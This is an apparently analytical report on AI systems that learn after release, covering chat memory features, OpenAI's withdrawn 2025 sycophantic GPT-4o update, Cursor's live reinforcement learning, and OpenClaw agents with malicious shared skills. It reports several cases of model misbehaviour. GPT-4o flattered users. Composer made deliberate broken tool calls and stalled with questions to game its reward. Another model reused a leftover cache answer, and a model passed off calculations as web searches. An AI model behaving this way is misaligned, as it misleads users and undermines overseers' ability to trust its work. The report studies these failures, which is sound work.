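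Gemini's users waited longest to see what it had learned. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced in August 2025 that Gemini would learn from past chats automatically, by default. Users could turn this off or delete the chats, but they got an editable summary only fifteen months later, in November 2026. Google's support page restricted the summary to paying adults in the US, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the US, so the official limits did not match who was in the first stage.

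When a user deleted a conversation in the older Claude system, the software also removed its content from the summary. In the newer system, the entries remain until the user deletes them separately. ChatGPT has worked this way from the start. OpenAI warned in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that deleting a chat did not delete the memories drawn from it.

Administrators have been able to turn memory off for a whole organisation, but have had limited means of checking what employees' memories contain or how they change. OpenAI gave owners of Enterprise accounts this switch in 2024. Anthropic also offers one, and turning memory off immediately deletes every employee's entries. In 2026, Anthropic changed the default for organisations from on to off. Owners can't view an employee's memory in the settings, though the company's data exports include it. The system logs an owner's decision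 to turn memory on or off, but not an employee's changes to individual entries. If somebody at the bookkeeping firm replaced "ask before paying a new supplier" with "pay new suppliers promptly", the log would not show the change.

### Two years of flawed versions

Patel expected "lots of heads up" because he thought companies want to release innovations quickly, so the public would see a "broken early version" of continual learning before one that worked. His prediction held for the early versions of memory. OpenAI says using its 2024 system could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and that the notes went out of date. The first version of dreaming helped, but OpenAI says it was never good enough to replace the saved notes.

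Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for the next stage. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, success at following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains for one year, but after 28 months of public use, ChatGPT's memory still failed about a quarter of the tests that depended on the passage of time. By then, people had had more than two years to study the faults of text memory.

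OpenAI also had a practical reason to release memory before it was finished. It says that problems with stale and incorrect memories appear when hundreds of millions of people use the system over several years. A few months of private testing could not have reproduced those conditions. Any form of learning that depends on long relationships with many different customers would probably need a similar period of public use.

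Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter on applied AI, counts more than twenty startups whose business depends on some form of learning from use. It expects continual learning to arrive in stages, starting with systems that save memories and revise their own instructions, because these are cheap and a person can inspect or undo the changes. It expects developers to be slower to let a deployed model change its own weights, since they would first need to work out how to handle forgetting and poisoning and how to restore an earlier version. Gradient Flow guesses that this kind of learning will take hold first in high-volume work where success is easy to measure.

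If that is right, years of imperfect text memory will come before routine learning in the weights. But text memory gives little indication of when learning in the weights will work. Getting better at choosing which notes to keep doesn't solve catastrophic forgetting, and a laboratory could solve forgetting without changing the notes that customers see. A regulator in 2025 could have learned from the memory releases that companies wanted their products to learn and would sell weak versions, but not whether learning in the weights was one year or ten years away.

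The record is also biased because it starts on the day each feature reached customers, and the announcements don't give the date employees began using it. A feature used inside the company for a year before release would look the same in the table as one released after a week.

### What companies used before the public did

Patel himself later gave the best counterexample in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which notes that four months passed between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos, in February 2026, and its public release. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations a version called Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use.

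Mythos Preview and Fable 5 look very similar before further training. On the charts that 机器之心 reproduced in December, both have a pre-training loss of 0.250, which measures how badly a model predicts text at that stage. Customers therefore seem to have got a model about as strong as the one employees had been using for four months, but with more safety work. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on 1 July.

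By the autumn Anthropic again had an internal model well ahead of its released ones. The charts also include the company's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released, scored 179.4. Three internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, and employees were already using the last of them. The November model led Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. Fable 5.1 had scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, which came out twelve weeks before it. At that rate the November model was about four months ahead of what customers could use, much the same as the gap with Mythos. This estimate assumes that a point is worth as much at the top of the scale as lower down, which may not be true. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a lower pre-training loss than its best public one.

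The gap may now grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures could keep up. The company also delayed its next large training run, which should slow its internal progress. But if employees keep using models that customers can't get, outsiders will have less chance to discover what those models do badly. Although the pause protects the public from a dangerous product, it also withholds the flawed early version that Patel expected the public to learn from.

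Publishing charts of internal progress makes up for some of this, but the charts might not show an advance in learning. They show almost exactly the same pre-training loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, yet GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. The improvement came from later training, which pre-training loss doesn't capture. The index measures only how well a model does when tested, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how much they would gain from a month of work. To show that difference, a company would have to publish scores with and without accumulated experience, as Asawa and colleagues did for public models.

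Outsiders with direct access could look for such an advance before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit independent evaluators, who would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Amodei has also suggested waiting some days after a new internal model finishes training before using it for AI research, to allow time to assess it. These measures would give a few people some warning, and they would then have to persuade the company or a government to act.

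How polished a learning agent is at release will probably depend on where it can practise. A system that learns the habits of thousands of firms needs those firms as customers, so its early mistakes will be public. But an agent that learns to write better software can practise on its developer's own code. The developer could improve it privately for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the first version customers saw might have few of the faults that made early ChatGPT memory easy to recognise as unfinished.

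## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

ChatGPT keeps a separate memory for each user, but everyone who uses the same version of the model shares its weights. In April 2025, over two days, OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, across the service. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it the following week.

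### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. To make each update, engineers first train the model to imitate good answers, then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them using reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response.

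The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The instructions given to the model may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

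Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the testing in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small share of users. A version that employees called HH did best, because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

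The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this impression, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against good results everywhere else and launched HH.

### From launch to withdrawal

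The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Friday's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that by Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the model "glazes" (flatters) "too much".

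OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and decided on Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. This was quicker than replacing the weights and reduced the worst of the flattery. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had the old version back and that paying users should get it later that day.

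### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for its opinion of a business plan that will run out of cash in June. A frank reply explains the problem. A flattering one calls the plan brilliant and mentions cash in passing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main reward signal gives the frank reply 0.8 for quality and the flattering one 0.5. Users' ratings favour flattery, with 0.4 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the other. If w is the weight that the developer gives to approval, then

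reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two separate improvements each add ten points, the frank reply stays ahead with either one alone, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. With both in place, the flattering reply moves ahead. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described the same pattern.

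Training can turn even a lead of 0.02 into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training on human preferences, also considers a simple alternative in which the software generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If one response in ten is flattering, and flattering responses score even slightly higher than frank ones, software that keeps the best of 20 responses will pick a flattering one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

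The problem is worse because a user can rate the reply within seconds but won't discover until June that the money has run out. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Memory may also contribute, since it gives the model more information about what the user hopes to hear. OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

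### One change, hundreds of millions of users

The case strongly supports the part of step 2 that concerns distribution, since one new checkpoint changed how ChatGPT behaved toward a very large number of people within two days. However, the update did not reach the whole fleet at launch. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that day that the update was not yet available to developers who built their own products on OpenAI's models, so a bookkeeping agent that another company ran on GPT-4o would have behaved as before. The delay was avoidable, since OpenAI had released its March update to customers and developers at the same time.

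The update also involved a limited form of pooling. OpenAI combined many users' ratings into one reward signal, and the updated model went out to all of them. This pooled only users' approval, and no user's skill at accounting or law passed to anyone else. Microsoft blamed hostile users for what happened to Tay, but the harm from GPT-4o did not require an attacker, because ordinary people could push it toward flattery by honestly rating the answers they liked.

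GPT-4o did not learn while people were using it. The new version had fixed weights like any other release, so a thumbs-up one day did not change the model that answered the next day. The case therefore provides little evidence about step 1. It doesn't support step 4 either, because no jump in ability followed. OpenAI said the update was better at technical problems, but it published no new benchmark results. The noticeable change was in what the model tended to do, so the episode is more relevant to step 5.

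Live learning might have made the flattery worse. If users rewarded flattering answers and training then produced more of them, each day's update could have reinforced the last. Or users might have tired of the praise and begun pressing thumbs-down, and live learning would then have corrected the fault. The small trial supports the first possibility and the public complaints the second, but people who complain on social media may not be typical of those who press the feedback buttons.

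### What the tests missed

The user trial could not have exposed the fault, because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI judged candidate models by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used them. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all of these. The expert testers were valuable because they judged by a different standard.

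After launch, the fault was easy to see because it affected ordinary conversations and users could compare the new version with the one they had just been using. Sycophancy that had built up earlier attracted less attention. Altman said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the late March version that OpenAI restored, so the rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but not all of it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because going back further would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

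OpenAI had received warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders got emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters can't show how many of these crises the chatbot caused, or how many a less flattering version would have prevented. They suggest that users and journalists will notice absurd praise, such as that for a cereal cafe, much sooner than harm that develops over months in private.

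In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and found that it was hard to withdraw a model people had used for over a year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. Altman quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. An agent that had spent a year learning how a firm worked would probably be even harder to withdraw, even if its developer had good reason to do so.

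### Whether the promised changes lasted

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, consider an extra trial with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has since started to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 on a test built to resemble real conversations, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the test may overstate the improvement if it misses the same kinds of sycophancy as that score. The fall in real use is better evidence, though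 it too depends on how OpenAI identifies sycophancy.

OpenAI also became quicker to catch some faults itself. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. It was slower to correct a mistake from 10 January 2026, when it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at some settings and accidentally shortened it at the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February, and its release notes have no entry about the January change before then. The notes do include small changes of tone, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teasing phrases at the end of answers, but the entries for that winter's updates list improvements but no known limitations.

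The promise to block launches is harder to assess, because outsiders rarely hear about a version that a company decides not to release. OpenAI faced a similar dilemma when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the model's responses were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The company released it anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the results differed. This was a better reason than in 2025, since OpenAI now checked the trials for harmful answers as well as popular ones. Still, it again gave more weight to reassuring results from users than to a worrying result from another test. The document covers emotional reliance but gives no separate score for sycophancy.

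The commercial reasons to please users remain. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. Anthropic has the problem too. Willison quotes its 2026 study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships.

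The most substantial improvement in testing came in June 2026, when OpenAI described a way to simulate a launch in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Software takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Graders then count the bad answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for the company's older tests.

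This kind of rehearsal would have suited the April update, because the fault appeared in everyday conversations, but only if somebody had told the graders to look for flattery. It also needs much less human effort than expert testing, which would matter if models changed often. But it regenerates only one answer at a time, so it could miss a harmful relationship that develops over weeks. It also can't reliably measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, and it can be badly wrong about more common behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

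## Cursor's coding models, retrained every few hours on live use

Cursor makes a program in which people write software with AI help. It has used its users' reactions to update two of its models, Tab and Composer, several times a day. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, using its users' ratings to produce a new version every few months. SpaceX finished buying Cursor on 14 August 2026, tbreak reported. By the end of November the product was called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

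### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever somebody types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Too many of its suggestions were wrong, which distracted programmers. Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer would do next, and showing nothing would be better.

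One solution is a filter that hides weak suggestions and leaves the model alone, which is how GitHub's rival product, Copilot, worked in 2022. Cursor changed Tab's own weights instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

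0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will stay silent whenever the chance of acceptance is lower than that.

Training then follows the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward J rises:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is Tab's action, R is the reward, and E is the average, which has to be taken over actions chosen by the version of the model being trained. Suppose Tab offers to rename variables far too often, and one update cuts these offers to a sensible level. If engineers train again on last week's records, which are full of rejected renames, they will push the offers down further, until Tab no longer makes even the ones programmers want. Fresh records would reflect the fix, but to get them Cursor has to release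 each new version and see how people respond. For Tab, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same work, and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall by 30%, which makes it easier to concentrate, but the number of useful suggestions would hardly change.

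### A new Composer every five hours

Composer does longer work. It is the model behind Cursor's agent, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor extended live training to it. (RL is reinforcement learning, the training by reward that OpenAI also used on GPT-4o.) Suppose a programmer asks Composer to repair a login page. It edits two files, and the programmer keeps one edit, reverses the other and complains that the menu has stopped working. The loop then runs as follows:

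1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, including this programmer.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words and code) from their sessions.
3. Cursor's systems convert the responses into rewards. The edit that the programmer kept would presumably count in the model's favour, and the complaint against it.
4. Training software calculates how to adjust all the model's weights to earn more reward, and changes them.
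5. Engineers' automatic tests check the new version for significant regressions. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the real work of Cursor's own staff.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts collecting again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, but simulating the programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer. Live training avoids this problem because the users are real.

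When Cursor tested live-trained versions of Composer 1.5 against the existing version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. No individual user could have noticed the first two changes. If programmers had previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%, and distinguishing that difference from chance would take thousands of edits in each group.

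Small gains can still add up. If dissatisfied messages fell by the reported proportion every week, they would drop by about four-fifths in a year. But Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced their results, and Cursor hasn't published a series of live trials that would show whether the gains continue or soon stop.

### Where the larger gains came from

The next version of Composer improved far more, through other kinds of training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives CursorBench scores of 38.0 for Composer 1, 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights that anyone can download, which scored 36.0. It trained this model further on a large body of code and then by trial and reward in simulated sessions. A benchmark score and a share of surviving edits are different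 measures, so the gains can't be compared exactly, but the simulated training clearly accounted for most of the improvement.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, called live training "pretty inefficient", partly because expensive chips stand idle while the company waits for data. Live training also can't turn a poor model into a good one, since nobody would use the poor one long enough to teach it anything. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure, described live training as the "cherry on top". He said that in simulation a model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times, so the training software can identify which attempts were better than usual for that task. With a real user's request, the model gets one attempt, and a failure might mean that it did badly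 or only that the task was hard.

Cursor has said little about live training in its later releases. *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that model's improvement to more training, new learning methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division then trained a series of broader models together. *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor's announcement of the latest of these, cites a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on tasks lasting many hours. Neither announcement mentions live training.

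Users still contributed to these models, but more slowly. Robinson's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) explains that Cursor sorts their ratings and comments to find weaknesses, then designs tests and training tasks to address them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data for that model, released in July 2026, included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them records of how developers worked with agents. This is pooling on a very large scale, and it reached beyond programming, because Grok 4.5 also handles finance and legal work. But Grok 4.5 was an ordinary release, which a company can test for as long as it likes.

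Cursor had not overtaken companies that release fixed models by the time of Composer 2.5. It should have if learning from live use already gave a decisive advantage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (65). This is only moderate evidence against the value of live learning, because Cursor had fewer chips and was building on somebody else's model. Composer 2.5 also cost about a tenth as much per task as the Anthropic model.

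### Two ways round the reward

During live training, Composer twice developed habits that raised its reward without helping anyone. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software at first threw away any example that contained a broken call, and Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. When an attempt with valid calls failed, training made similar attempts less likely, but a broken call kept the example out of training and so avoided the penalty. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the engineers noticed the problem. The engineers fixed it by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as bad results.

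Composer's other habit was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The habit was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Engineers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable.

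Tab's reward has the same feature, since silence earns zero and a rejected suggestion earns less. That gave Tab the restraint its designers wanted, but in an agent that people ask to do a job, having a safe way to avoid the job was a fault. Users need different things from the two, and the reward didn't contain enough information about those needs.

Models can also game simulated training. When Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature in one simulated task, it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes gaming a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object. Each attempt, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". They also say that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. GPT-4o's reward did not meet that condition,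 and the model flattered users.

The two cases give some support to the idea that people will notice when a learning agent goes wrong. But both faults changed something engineers could easily count, the number of invalid calls or edits, and programmers usually respond to Composer's edits within an hour. If training favoured code that worked immediately but had a security hole, users would keep the edits and complain less, and Cursor's measures would improve.

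### How far the loop bears out the argument

Cursor gives the clearest confirmation so far of steps 2 and 3. A company can train a model's weights on live use across its fleet, combine the lessons and give every user the result on the same day. Distributing the new weights takes little time. During Composer 2's training, software sent only the changes in the weights to data centres in the United States and Europe, a few gigabytes for a model of a trillion weights. Dzhulgakov says this usually took less than a minute, plus a pause of perhaps 30 seconds to load the new version, and Cassano says live training uses the same technology. Cursor did this with tens of thousands of chips, so the largest developers could certainly do the same.

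Composer's training may not stay so fully pooled across users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, whose ways of writing code differ from the average. Each version would learn from fewer people, and what one learned would not automatically reach the others.

The measured results don't support step 4, because they were small improvements in one kind of work. That work was also unusually well suited to live learning, since programmers accept or reject an edit soon after they see it, which gives the training software a reward it can use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems should keep learning after release wherever such feedback exists. Besides Tab, they discuss the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 let the software that matches drivers with passengers learn from the outcomes of its own decisions. This earned Lyft more than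 $30 million a year in extra revenue, but only after extensive trials, because its engineers found it hard to trust an algorithm that could update itself. Both systems fit the expectation that live learning will come first to narrow, high-volume work with a clear measure of success.

Programming is a narrow field, but it has wide effects because programmers build AI. Robinson says every member of Cursor's machine-learning team has a fleet of agents that can help launch and supervise training runs. Cursor also used large groups of agents to construct practice tasks for Grok 4.5, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. A coding agent that learned quickly from its work could therefore speed up the development of its own successor. Cursor has not published a measurement of how much its agents speed up its research.

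### If the loop had a better learner

Someone who expects a sudden jump can reply that the gains are modest because Cursor's loop lacks the efficient way of learning that step 1 supposes. The other parts are already in place. On this view, the small gains are weak evidence of what would happen if an engineer replaced today's method with an efficient one.

The reply is strong because the loop wastes most of what users tell it. A programmer may write that the menu broke because both pages share a style sheet. A reward reduces that explanation to a number, which shows that something went wrong but not what. A method used to train Composer 2.5 shows how a model could learn more from each mistake. Cursor inserted a short hint at the point where the model had gone wrong, such as a list of the available tools. The hint made the model more likely to choose correctly, and training then adjusted the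 weights so that it would make the same choice without the hint.

Cursor supplied those hints itself. If users' explanations could replace them, the model would learn much more from each session. The experiment in which a small model learned a user's preference within 500 interactions suggests that this can work for preferences, but those are easier to learn than new engineering skills. According to Latent Space, a researcher at Cursor hopes for models that encounter a bug once and store the lesson permanently in their weights. That would be much closer to step 1 than anything Cursor has reported.

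Waiting for results would still slow an efficient learner. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its retraining cycle eventually, because agents are taking on longer tasks. Users will then give feedback less often, but it should be more informative because they will be judging complete pieces of work.

### Five hours to find a fault

A five-hour cycle allows almost five releases a day. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the GPT-4o rollout to decide that the new version was unacceptable. In that time Cursor could release 14 more versions, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. This may not matter much if the updates are small, because one bad version can do only limited damage. But if the model learned as efficiently as the argument supposes, each version could differ substantially from the last.

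Automatic tests are therefore the main protection, but they have weaknesses. If they compare each version only with its predecessor, they can miss gradual drift, since losing a tenth of a point at every release would add up to more than three points in a week. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes five evaluations besides CursorBench, which test how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, avoids unwanted edits, writes good code and deals with interruptions. These are sensible checks on a coding assistant, but none is designed to show whether the model has become more willing to help a hacker. Cursor did add safeguards for Grok 4.5's hacking abilities, as part of a major release.

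CursorBench has already failed once as an independent check. An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5, which gave the model an advantage because the benchmark is drawn largely from that code. Cursor disclosed the mistake and removed the data for later models. Cassano also says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. He gave no figures, but if this happens during testing, good results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave for users.

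Cursor could spend longer reviewing each version, but this would slow training. The data must come from the version being trained, so Cursor can't make the next update until people are using the last one. Adding two days of review to each cycle would cut the number of updates from about 34 a week to three. Cursor could instead give new versions to 1% of users and learn from them while everyone else kept a version that people had examined properly. Tab would still get four million requests a day, but Composer needs billions of tokens for each update and would take a hundred times as long to collect them.

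## OpenClaw agents that share skills and memory files

One company runs Cursor's models, collects the feedback and sends out the new weights. No one has that role for OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Each owner chooses a model, often through an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and decides what the agent may do. The agents store what they learn as text, which owners can share without involving the company that trained the model.

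Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in Austria in late 2025 as a weekend project. By February 2026, it was one of the most widely deployed personal agents, according to Johnston and Incera (2026) in *Generative AI Digest*. They attribute the attention it received to agents that kept a lasting identity, refined their own behaviour and could act on a computer without a person approving each step.

### An agent in a folder

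OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the files that make one agent different from another. SOUL.md sets the agent's personality, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md contains its operating instructions, and USER.md lists its owner's preferences. The program loads all three at the start of every session, so a model with fixed weights takes on the same character each time. The agent also keeps a daily log and stores long-term facts and decisions in MEMORY.md. A bookkeeping agent could note the accountant's correction in Monday's log and later move the rule about annual premiums to MEMORY.md. Bau Lab, a university research group, runs such agents, and its *OpenClaw AI Agents* says they install tools, fix bugs and document what they learn.

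These updates are easy to inspect and fairly limited. The owner can read and edit every file, and by default the program loads at most 60,000 characters (about 10,000 words) of these files into a session. OpenClaw recommends that owners treat the folder as private and keep it in Git, a system that records each change, so that they can recover earlier versions. Each agent normally has its own folder, so a lesson in one agent's memory doesn't automatically reach any other.

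Skills are easier to share. A skill is a package of written instructions for a task, such as downloading bank statements and matching them to invoices, and sometimes includes small programs. Anyone with a suitable account can publish a skill on ClawHub, the project's public registry, and other owners can install it. The skill runs with whatever access the agent already has to files, programs and accounts.

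### Many agents, far fewer owners

From late January 2026, agents could also exchange text on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit. They could post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, and linking an account to a human owner was optional. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares the agents to programmers who visit an advice site alongside their jobs. The forum was meant only for agents, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that it had weak or no checks on whether a person was operating an account.

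Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents when *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) collected its data. Only about 185,000 of them, or 12%, posted or commented during the study. The security company Wiz, whose investigation the paper cites, found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. The number of registered agents later passed two million, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), and the forum's homepage eventually showed 2.8 million.

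The number of owners is a better guide than the number of agents to how much the agents could learn from one another. Eighty-eight agents that belong to one person probably have similar instructions and do similar work, so pooling their lessons adds little. But that owner can change all 88 at once with a single decision.

The forum had lost nearly all its momentum by early March, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay by Egg Syntax about how such agents might spread. Meta bought the forum that month, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). OpenClaw itself kept growing, and in July its new foundation said that people were creating 4.5 million agents a week. At that rate they would create 54 million in twelve weeks, more than organisations had registered on Microsoft's platform in about six months, so many were probably duplicates or short-lived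 experiments.

### Malicious skills

At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Within days of the surge in interest, criminals were publishing malicious skills, most of which posed as cryptocurrency tools and stole passwords, wallets or other data. Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills in early February. Between 1 and 3 February the researcher Paul McCarty reported 386, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. By 5 February researchers had counted 1,184, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

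Estimates of the malicious share differ even more. Bitdefender put it at about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classed 49 of 2,556 skills (just under 2%) as likely to be malicious. The researchers examined different samples, and a few publishers could greatly inflate the totals. All 1,184 packages came from 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. It can also be hard to tell a dangerous skill from a merely powerful one, since a legitimate skill for paying bills needs much of the access that a thief would want. IT Brief UK reports that one skill triggered 173 scanner warnings, but OpenClaw's review classed it as suspicious rather than malicious.

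On 7 February OpenClaw's maintainers announced that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, would scan every published skill. The registry would block skills judged malicious, put warnings on suspicious ones and rescan every skill daily. The maintainers called this "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain harmful instructions written in ordinary language, without any recognisable malware.

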